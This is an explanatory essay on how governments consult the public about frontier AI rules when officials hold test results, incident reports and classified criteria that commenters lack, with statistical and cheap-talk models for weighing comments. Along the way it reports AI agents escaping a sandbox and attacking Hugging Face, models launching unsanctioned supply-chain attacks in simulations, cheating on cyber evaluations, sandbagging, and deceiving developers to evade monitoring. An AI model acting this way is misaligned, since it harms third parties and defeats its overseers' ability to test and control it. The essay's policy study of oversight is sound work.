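# Public consultation on frontier AI rules when the government holds the relevant information

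## What does consultation on frontier AI rules consist of?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose misuse or failure could cause severe harm. Governments have begun to write rules for the companies that train these models (the developers). They usually hold a consultation, which is a formal invitation for people outside government to comment on a rule before it becomes binding. Consultations traditionally serve, in part, to give officials facts they lack. The assumption that officials lack the relevant facts is less reliable for frontier AI, because some governments now hold test results, incident reports and classified criteria that most commenters cannot see.

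Legal definitions of "frontier" differ. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers any foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmarking process. Because that threshold stays classified, outsiders can't argue that it is too high or too low, as they can with New York's.

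In rulemaking, an executive body makes binding or quasi-binding rules under powers granted by a legislature. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines it more narrowly as the "agency process for formulating, amending, or repealing a rule". Quasi-binding rules include the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI statute. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way.

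### The bodies that make the rules and the bodies that inform them

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models in the European Union. Its powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export controls, including those on the chips that train frontier models. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models but makes no rules. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) its officials have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. The National Security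 Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, runs no public consultations on AI, but its director decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409. These bodies can shape practice without making rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions, which CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published in October 2026.

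In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI policy and consults on it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the department, tests models but does not make rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. In New York, DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services, will implement the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027.

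The AI Office can both evaluate models and consult on the rules for them. Elsewhere, testers and rule-makers mostly work in different organisations, so the officials who read comments may not know what the tests found.

### One consultation from start to finish

The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the American procedure stage by stage. Suppose an agency wants developers to report certain test results.

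A consultation may begin with a request for information, which seeks facts and views before any draft exists. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department body, issued one about open model weights, the files that let anyone download and run a trained model. Australia's industry department sought views through a discussion paper, and *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares both exercises with one in Colombia. A consultation can stop at this stage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 AI-related dockets (the public files of US consultations) that had drawn an official response. The responses it counts include guidance documents, white papers and reports, none of which binds a developer.

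In the EU, a "request for information" is instead a formal demand that the AI Office sends to a company, which can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq dates the first such requests under the AI Act to 29 August 2026.

If the US agency proceeds, it drafts a rule. If the draft is significant because of its economic effects or the policy questions it raises, the agency must estimate costs and benefits and consider alternatives, and a White House office reviews the draft before the public sees it. The review generally takes up to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, along with its legal authority, its reasoning and the important data it used. When evidence is classified or commercially secret, the data is the hardest of these to publish.

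The agency then opens a comment period. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't set its length. A standing executive order recommends at least 60 days, while the Office of the Federal Register says the period generally runs 30 to 60 days, and 180 or more for complex rules. Anyone may submit a comment. The agency can also hold hearings, extend the deadline, or open another round for commenters to respond to one another.

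After the comment period closes, the agency must base the rule on the record of comments, data, expert opinions and facts it has gathered, rather than simply on how many comments were for or against the proposal. It must respond to every "significant" comment, which *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2021) describes as one that offers new information or analysis, or a reasoned argument for changing the proposal. A single good comment can therefore outweigh thousands of form letters. If the record contains persuasive objections, the agency may drop or amend the rule, and a major change may require a second draft and more comment.

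The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, in which it sets out the facts it relied on and answers the major criticisms. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a significant rule.

The EU has a similar written step. In 2026, for example, the Commission had a draft regulation on how the AI Office would conduct certain enforcement proceedings, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, responded with its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

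Consultation can be slow. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a US air-quality standard for which officials took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. AI dockets are far smaller. The 40 that Tran and colleagues studied drew 13,698 comments in total, and only 2,664 remained after the researchers removed very short submissions, mass-campaign duplicates and unusable files. But developers replace their best models within months, so a frontier AI rule that took three years would arrive several model generations late. That gives officials a reason to shorten the process or bypass it.

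### Comment after the fact, drafting groups, panels and private meetings

With an interim final rule, the agency puts the rule into force first and takes comments afterwards. US agencies ordinarily need "good cause" to do this, such as an emergency, but export controls have a separate exemption. BIS issued interim controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later through further interim rules. One of these, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023, a month before its comment deadline of 18 December. A more recent interim rule concerns foreign companies that use advanced US chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November 2026 and its comment deadline as 19 January 2027.

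The 2023 revision suggests that officials do read late comments. But the commenter is criticizing a rule that companies have already spent money to obey, and the agency has to admit a mistake to agree. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the 2026 rule, so the comments go to an agency that did not choose the policy.

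Drafting groups bring outsiders in much earlier. For the EU code of practice, the European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* (2024) combined a written consultation with an invitation to join a nine-month drafting process. Developers, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics could take part in a plenary with four working groups, whose chairs were to synthesise participants' submissions. The US counterpart is negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency invites interested groups to seek consensus on a text and may then adopt the result as its proposed rule. Executive Order 14409 has a much narrower version. It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers" for early government access to models, names no other outside participants for that task, and provides for no public comment.

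Expert panels are smaller still. The Commission draws on the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. The AI Office also recruits experts for single questions. The European Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts for a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for risk on the largest scale. A panel can bring in facts and catch errors, but its members have no mandate to speak for the people a rule affects.

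Private meetings leave the least public record. American agencies routinely talk informally with interested organisations before drafting a rule, but a public docket usually follows. Executive Order 14409 had no docket because the procedure for agency rules does not apply to presidential orders. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May 2026, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected, and signed a narrower text in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). If that account is right, a few private objections changed federal policy on frontier models, and nobody outside can check what the executives argued or whether it was true.

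### Four purposes

Consultation gives officials facts, lets people express their values and interests, gives outsiders a chance to catch official errors, and helps make the resulting rule legitimate. A government has an information advantage when it has relevant facts that commenters lack and cannot easily get. That advantage affects these four purposes differently.

Officials seem to prize the facts that commenters supply. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Supplying facts is also the purpose of consultation that clearly matters less when the government already has them. If government testers have measured how well a model finds software flaws, a commenter's estimate from public benchmarks adds little. But commenters can still supply facts the government lacks.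 BIS's remote-access rule expects exporters to obtain records of how foreign data centres check their customers. Officials could have excellent intelligence on who uses American chips and still not know whether a data centre in Malaysia can produce such records at a reasonable cost, which its operator would know.

Questions about values and interests are different, because no test result settles how much risk is acceptable or who should pay to reduce it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A regulator that knew everything about past incidents would still have to choose between those deadlines, weighing early warning against the burden on a company in the middle of an emergency. People who have not seen the evidence may misjudge what they want. Someone who believes that current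 models are harmless, for example, will place little value on early warning. That seems to me a reason to tell people more before asking them, and too small a problem to justify not asking them.

Officials also make mistakes, such as misreading statutes, setting thresholds that catch the wrong firms and drawing conclusions that their data do not support. A government with secret evidence needs outside checking at least as much as any other, since fewer people have looked at the evidence. Secrecy also makes that checking harder. Commenters can still examine a proposal's wording, legal authority and logic, but they cannot rerun tests that they have not seen.

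Caputo treats oversight as one criterion of legitimacy, and argues that people cannot meaningfully review or contest government action that they cannot understand. He says outsiders need to follow the reasons and evidence for a decision and identify who made it. (The authorship of the remote-access rule bears on the second need.) *Lost in Translation* starts from the older idea of democratic government as a dialogue with constituents. On either view, people who must live under a rule have a claim to a hearing, even if they tell officials nothing new. But a hearing can be a formality. Tran and colleagues report Love's argument that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build records that will stand up in court, while keeping their freedom to decide as they like. Consultation of this kind protects the agency, but it makes the rule legitimate only to people who believe they were heard.

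### Developers, government and the public

The familiar worry about regulation is that the agency depends on the industry for information about its technology. With frontier AI, it helps to consider the public as a third party. Developers know the most, because they train the models and test them first. The government knows part of this, from what developers hand over and from its own tests. The public knows what developers or the government publish.

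Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. Officials may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Companies and the government can therefore exchange information without putting it in a public docket. New York's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but they send their incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal use to the state.

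The ranking has exceptions. Intelligence services may know of threats that developers have missed, and a hospital or school may notice a harm before any developer or official does. The ranking is still a good enough description of who can see test results.

This arrangement creates two problems. The first is the danger of information capture, in which developers gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume or complexity of the information they supply. The second is withheld evidence, which officials rely on but do not publish because it is classified, commercially secret or security-sensitive. A government that tests models itself depends less on developers, but unless its testers publish their findings, it also widens its information advantage over everyone else. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

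Developers can submit comments to the same docket as universities and private citizens. Their comments may concern evidence that the developers produced and that no other commenter has seen.

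## What does government know about frontier models that the public does not?

Governments know more than the public about what unreleased models can do in a few dangerous fields, mainly cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and about how well developers' safeguards hold up. Their additional knowledge of incidents is patchy, and they know little more than a well-informed outsider about compliance costs and effects on users. Most of what they know comes from developers, who often share it voluntarily.

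### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in August 2024, MeriTalk reports, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. All five take part voluntarily, and CAISI had no permanent legal standing at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

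Government testers can get much more access to a model than customers do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI, a center within NIST, has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. An outsider who asks a released model to plan a cyberattack may learn only that it refuses, while a tester with one of these versions can measure whether the model is able to plan one. CAISI's agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments.

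The announcement names no tested model and gives no results. The UK and US institutes did publish joint tests of two American models in late 2024, and in 2026 they released a preliminary joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But ABC News reported that CAISI has since stopped publishing its research. The benchmark behind Executive Order 14409 is also classified.

### UK AISI's tests

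Developers also work with UK AISI voluntarily. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI in which its staff look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. Microsoft has agreed to supply models to the British and American institutes before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. In August 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

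Britain's AISI publishes far more than its American counterpart now does. In 2026 it released evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on.) Anyone commenting on a British rule can cite that finding but can't rerun the test on an unreleased model.

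Published findings also go out of date quickly. Computer Weekly covered aggregated results from UK AISI in which no tested model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. In 2026 the institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. The case was unusual because the government ran the test and had first-hand knowledge of the incident.

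Outsiders can learn some of what government knows about frontier capabilities by testing open-weight models. UK AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An independent researcher can therefore measure roughly what the frontier could do half a year ago. This information is useful for a rule about general levels of capability, but much less useful for a rule prompted by one new model.

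### Documents and requests under the AI Act

The AI Office can compel developers to give it information. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model and what their evaluations found, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the Act's computing threshold. Article 91 allows the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand further information, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code.

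The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026. Under the documentation duty, a developer hands over the file only when the AI Office asks for it, so officials have to know which model to ask about and what to ask.

The public gets much less. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and the Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential material they obtain. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that Article 78(5) makes an exception for other governments. The Commission and member states may share confidential information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. The Commission could therefore share a developer's file with the US government without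 any European commenter seeing it.

### Reports to California

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to disclose some information to the public and some only to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

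California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of report that are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state therefore knows more than the public about incidents and about what happens inside the companies, but the law gives it no test results for a released model beyond those on the developer's website.

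Even that advantage is small, because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

A case in July 2026 showed how much can fall outside this definition. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed computing environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena had also doubted that the law applied. They thought the agents had arguably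 deceived OpenAI, but that it would be hard to show a material increase in catastrophic risk when the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI. If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell the state only the date, why the incident qualified, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what such a report could omit, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

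Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first official count may come in the state's annual incident report, which will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the report as due on 1 January 2027.

Several parties now want the state to receive more information. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI has asked California to amend its AI safety law "to expand safeguards". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies check their claims. It lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as unfinished work.

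### Who knows most about what

The table compares the three parties across six kinds of information. The rankings are judgements based on the channels described above, and individual cases will differ.

| Kind of information | Who knows most | What government has | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Developer, with government close behind in cyber and weapons-related fields | Tests of unreleased models, some without safeguards | Published summaries and their own tests of released models |
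| Safeguards | Developer | Results of its own attempts to break them | Published frameworks and attacks on released products |
| Incidents | Developer, unless a victim or tester notices first | Reports that meet a legal threshold, and its own testing incidents | Victims' accounts, journalism and independent investigations |
| Training plans | Developer, by a wide margin | EU notifications and documents; elsewhere mostly what companies volunteer | Company announcements and estimates |
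| Compliance cost | Developer for its own costs, other regulated firms for theirs | Estimates and what firms claim | Direct knowledge, if the rule covers them |
| Effects on users | Nobody has the full picture | Its own studies and complaints to public bodies | Direct experience and independent research |

Most governments know least about developers' training plans. SB 53 does not require developers to describe a model they intend to train, and testers usually get access to a model only once it exists. A reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered such plans in the United States. This gap matters for any rule that takes a year or more to write, because officials need to know about the next models as well as the current ones.

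Nobody can find out the cost of complying with a rule by testing a model. A developer knows how many engineers it would need to produce a report, but has a reason to exaggerate. Smaller firms that build products on a frontier model know their own costs, which the developer may not. An agency can ask for accounts and compare companies' estimates, but the comparison requires responses from several firms.

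Government's advantage over the public is weakest on how models affect users. Developers have records of how people use their products, but they don't necessarily see what happens afterwards in a classroom, a clinic or a marriage. UK AISI has run its own studies, for example on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, but CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

### Why government's knowledge is second-hand and partial

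Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can decline a request and has a large say in which model testers receive, when they receive it and what they learn about how it was made. In 2023, soon after three companies had promised the British government early access to their models, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that such access cannot replace written reports from the developer. They gave three reasons. A developer may run evaluations that the government lacks the skill or capacity to run. Some facts, such as the amount of computing power used in training, are not visible to someone using the finished model. And a report can arrive before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

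The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company can control what outside investigators examine. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded to the attack. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". METR and Redwood are not government bodies, but officials who rely on voluntary access have no stronger right to demand information.

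Tests can also give the wrong answer. Evaluators normally cap the computing power that an AI agent may use on a task. UK AISI found that raising the cap changed how capable an agent appeared, how hard a task it could solve and how fast frontier capabilities seemed to be advancing. A low cap can therefore hide an ability that a well-funded attacker would find. The institute has also tried ten methods for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

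Test results can also overstate a model's ability at the intended task, because the model may get the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can catch some of this by reading the transcripts. A developer may also keep changing a model after handing over an early version, so the results may not quite describe the product people use.

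These errors affect positive and negative results differently. If testers watch a model complete a cyberattack without cheating, they have good evidence that it can. If it fails, they have learned only that it failed with that budget, those tools and that prompting method. Officials who tell the public that tests found no danger therefore have weaker evidence than officials who announce that tests found a danger.

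Accurate findings still have to reach the people who write the rule. In the United States, CAISI shares its work through a taskforce on national security testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* named the founding members in 2024, including the Defense and Energy departments, the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health, but not BIS. BIS may have joined since, as the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, and it can also talk to CAISI directly because they are in the same department. But an agency's experts who take part in the testing may not be the people who write its rules.

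California divides the work in a similar way. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the legal definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking into account input from academics, industry and the open-source community. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to other state agencies. The law has no such provision for the summaries of internal-use risks, and it limits access to them to staff with a specific need to know. The officials who receive outside input on the definitions may therefore never read what developers have told the state about their most advanced models.

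### Is the larger gap with developers or with the public?

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that the pressing problem is how little governments can find out about frontier models. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against published science, but the most advanced AI models stay inside companies, protected by trade secret law and staff confidentiality agreements. On her account, what governments, the public and most academic scientists know about these models comes largely from what companies have chosen to disclose.

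Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a compulsory national registry of frontier models. Developers would disclose each model's size, training data and safety tests, along with what they know of its capabilities and risks. Only the government would see the entries, as with tax returns. Hadfield argues that if the government doesn't yet have information about what it might regulate, getting that information comes first. She accepts that some facts should be public but leaves them to separate transparency rules, which could run in parallel.

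There is also a practical case for confidentiality. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that reporting duties could discourage developers from running evaluations that might reveal risks, and suggested that officials give assurances about how they would use the results. They still wanted a consultation period for academics and other outside organisations on policy recommendations based on the reports. They did not explain how outsiders could judge those recommendations when only a few trusted officials would read the full reports.

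The case for more openness towards the public rests largely on what outsiders have achieved with published material. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had used OpenAI's safety framework to allege that the company broke SB 53 when it released a new model. The dispute was over how to read the framework's wording, and the group may have been wrong. But it could make a specific, checkable accusation only because the law required OpenAI to publish the framework. Arnold and Llerena write that after the Hugging Face attack, academics, policy specialists and employees of rival companies used public facts to work out which questions OpenAI still had to answer. Reuters journalists linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in which agents hijacked a German website. A registry open only to officials would not have helped any of these people.

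The information gap between developers and government looks wider than the one between government and the public. It covers nearly every row of the table and leaves officials unable to check much of what companies tell them. But the second gap is easier to narrow, because officials already have the material. Arnold and Llerena argue that once someone has generated information, they have already borne most of the cost, so agencies should pass it to policymakers who can use it and, where appropriate, to the public.

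The main objection to publication is that developers will share less if they expect it. This is somewhat persuasive where access is voluntary, as it is for CAISI and UK AISI, and less so for the AI Office, which can fine a company that refuses. Even where access is voluntary, the risk may be small. UK AISI published its findings on GPT-5.5 and on cheating in its cyber evaluations, and it still tested OpenAI's next flagship model.

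## How much weight should a better-informed regulator give to a public comment?

Officials may know more than a commenter about what a model can do and less about what a rule would cost, so they need a way to decide how much each comment should change their minds. If an official and a commenter are both honestly estimating the same fact, the official can use statistics to calculate exactly how much weight to give the comment.

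Every estimate has a variance, a measure of how widely it would scatter if its maker repeated the work many times. Suppose both estimates are unbiased (right on average), their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and nobody has any other evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then produces a weighted average in which each estimate's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. With two estimates, that works out as:

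weight on the comment = regulator's variance ÷ (regulator's variance + commenter's variance)

In an invented example, a regulator uses its tests to estimate a model's danger at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, with a typical error of 2 points (a variance of 4). A university researcher who has only the released version of the model submits a comment estimating the danger at 70, with a typical error of 6 points (a variance of 36). The comment gets a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 36), or 0.1, so the regulator should move its estimate from 60 to 61. The researcher's typical error is three times as large as the regulator's, but the comment gets only a ninth of the tests' weight because the weights depend on the squares of the typical errors.

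The variances might be reversed for estimates of the cost of complying with a rule. The estimate of a firm that would have to comply might have a variance of 4 and the regulator's a variance of 36, so the firm's comment gets a weight of 0.9. If the regulator first estimated the cost at 60 on some index and the firm estimated it at 70, the regulator should revise its estimate to 69.

*Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (Farina, Newhart and Heidt, 2013) describes a real comment of this sort, from an online forum at Cornell University on proposed US transport rules. One rule would have required electronic recorders in trucks, and the Department of Transportation expected savings on paperwork to offset some of the cost. Owners of small trucking firms replied that they had no support staff to save on, because their drivers did the paperwork in their own time.

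The weight therefore belongs to a single claim. One letter may deserve 0.1 on its first page and 0.9 on its second.

### Shared errors and released data

The regulator's variance of 4 may be too low. Suppose officials got it by running the same kind of test 25 times, each run with a variance of 100, and averaging the results. Averaging reduces random error (100 ÷ 25 = 4), but not error that all 25 runs share, such as error from too low a cap on computing power or from a flaw that lets the model cheat.

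Officials who know about such a mistake should correct for it. If they only suspect one, and don't know which way it points, they should add its variance to that of their tests. If this shared error has a variance of 32, the tests' total variance is 36, the same as the researcher's, so the weights are equal and the best estimate is 65. More testing of the same kind would barely help, because even an unlimited number of runs would leave the 32 in place, and the comment should still get a weight of 0.47.

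This assumes the researcher used a different method from the government's. If she used the same flawed test, her errors would tend to match the government's, and averaging their estimates would give a result hardly more accurate than either one.

Publishing the test data creates a related problem, because it makes comments more accurate but less independent. Suppose that in the first example, without the shared error, the regulator publishes its 60 before the researcher writes. She combines it with her own 70 and submits 61, with a variance of 3.6. The right estimate is still 61, with the same variance. But an official who mistook her figure for an independent estimate would count the government's tests twice. The official would give her figure slightly more weight than the tests and arrive at about 60.5 with a variance of 1.9, moving too little from 60 and becoming too confident.

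A comment that only repeats the published figure should get no weight, however accurate the figure is. Officials should therefore give weight to what a comment adds to the released data, such as a new test or a new analysis of existing tests. They could make this easier by asking commenters to report their own evidence separately.

The new analysis may be worth more than a rival estimate. In the example with the shared error, the researcher's independent figure cut the variance from 36 to 18. If she instead reads the published test logs, finds the flaw and shows officials how to correct it, the variance falls from 36 to 4, even though she offers no opinion on how dangerous the model is. This is the strongest statistical argument for letting outsiders see the evidence, and officials who are sure of their own tests are the most likely to overlook it.

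### Commenters who want something

Developers, trade associations and campaign groups care which rule is adopted, and may slant what they tell officials. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects them both. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" when it takes no money or effort to send, the receiver cannot verify it, and the sender faces no penalty for a false message. In the model, each side knows how far the other's interests differ from its own, and the receiver cannot commit in advance to how it will respond.

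In the simplest version, the uniform-quadratic case, a developer knows how much burden a reporting rule would place on it, and the regulator doesn't. The burden is a number between 0 and 1, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants to grant leniency equal to the burden. The developer wants more than that by a fixed amount b, called its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the leniency it wants and the leniency granted.

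The developer cannot credibly report a precise burden in this setting. If the regulator believed the figure, the developer would add b to the true burden. A regulator who knew this would subtract b, which would give the developer a reason to add 2b instead.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the developer reports only a "low" or a "high" burden, with the dividing line at some point c. A regulator who hears "low" knows that the burden lies between 0 and c, and grants the midpoint, c/2. One who hears "high" grants (1 + c)/2. The developer will use the two words honestly only if it is indifferent between them at the line itself. There it wants c + b, so c + b must lie halfway between the two grants:

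c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3 and the regulator grants either 0.15 or 0.65. A developer with a burden of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. This one word cuts the regulator's average squared error by 63%. With a bias of 0.2, the line moves down to 0.1 and the reduction drops to 27%. At a bias of 0.25, the line reaches 0. The developer would then report a high burden whatever its true burden was, so the regulator would learn nothing.

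Adding more categories, such as "medium", does not make communication possible. The same condition has to hold at every dividing line, so each category must be 4b wider than the one below it. At a bias of 1/4, the second category would have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale, which leaves no room for the first.

*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the original proof that equilibria with such categories exist and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem stands. The figure of 1/4 applies only to this case, and nobody can measure a real developer's bias on that scale. More generally, talk can carry more information when the two sides want similar things. A regulator can therefore learn something from a developer's unsupported opinion when the two mostly agree, but should expect to learn very little when their aims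 differ widely.

The model also allows an outcome in which comments convey no information, even when the bias is small. If officials ignore every comment, commenters have no reason to write informative ones, and officials then lose nothing by ignoring them. A regulator with excellent tests could easily start ignoring comments, and it would then lose what commenters know about costs along with their weaker guesses about danger.

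Consulting several interested parties can help. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) studies cheap talk with more than one sender, where each sender may observe the facts with slight errors. The receiver benefits from consulting senders whose biases are small and point in opposite directions, though even they will not reveal everything. A regulator might hear from a developer that wants a slightly looser rule and a safety group that wants a slightly stricter one. But all the senders in Lu's model observe the facts. A safety group that has not seen the test results cannot test a developer's claims against them, so withholding evidence from the public also weakens the regulator's best check on what developers say.

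### Claims that officials can check

Comments don't have to be cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's cheap-talk approach with a line of work that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981. In that work, the receiver can verify information, and the sender may withhold it but cannot lie.

Officials can then treat a company's silence as evidence. Suppose they know that several developers have measured how many staff hours an incident report takes. The developer with the highest figure will publish it, because it supports a lenient rule. Officials can infer that the others have lower figures, which gives the developer with the next highest a reason to publish too, and so on. This reasoning fails if officials don't know whether a company has measured the hours, because a silent company may have no figure to publish.

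In practice, people often communicate through several channels, and lying has worse consequences in some than in others. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added to the model a channel in which lying is penalized. In the EU, a developer can give its opinion in a consultation, but it risks a fine if it misleads the AI Office in answer to a formal request. Officials have good reason to trust the answer to the formal request more than the consultation comment, even if the wording is identical.

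When a commenter has a stake in the rule, officials should weigh the commenter's claim by the evidence for it. Once they have checked a developer's cost estimate against its records or a rival's figures, the developer's motives matter much less.

Who can check a comment's claims also matters. When a developer sends test logs to the government in confidence, officials can verify the developer's claims but other commenters can't, so the regulator has to find any errors in the logs by itself.

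### Values, and regulators with interests of their own

Both models treat a comment as information about a fact, but many comments express values, and test results cannot settle disagreements about values. Two people who know the same facts can still give different answers, and a formula that averages those answers treats the disagreement as measurement error.

US law allows public comments to include opinions as well as facts. Law professor Nina Mendelson points out in *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (The Regulatory Review, 2021) that the Administrative Procedure Act invites "written data, views, or arguments". One of her examples is a disability rule that raised the question of how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of someone in a wheelchair. An agency's engineers may know what the bathroom costs, but they are no better able than the wheelchair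 user to judge its importance.

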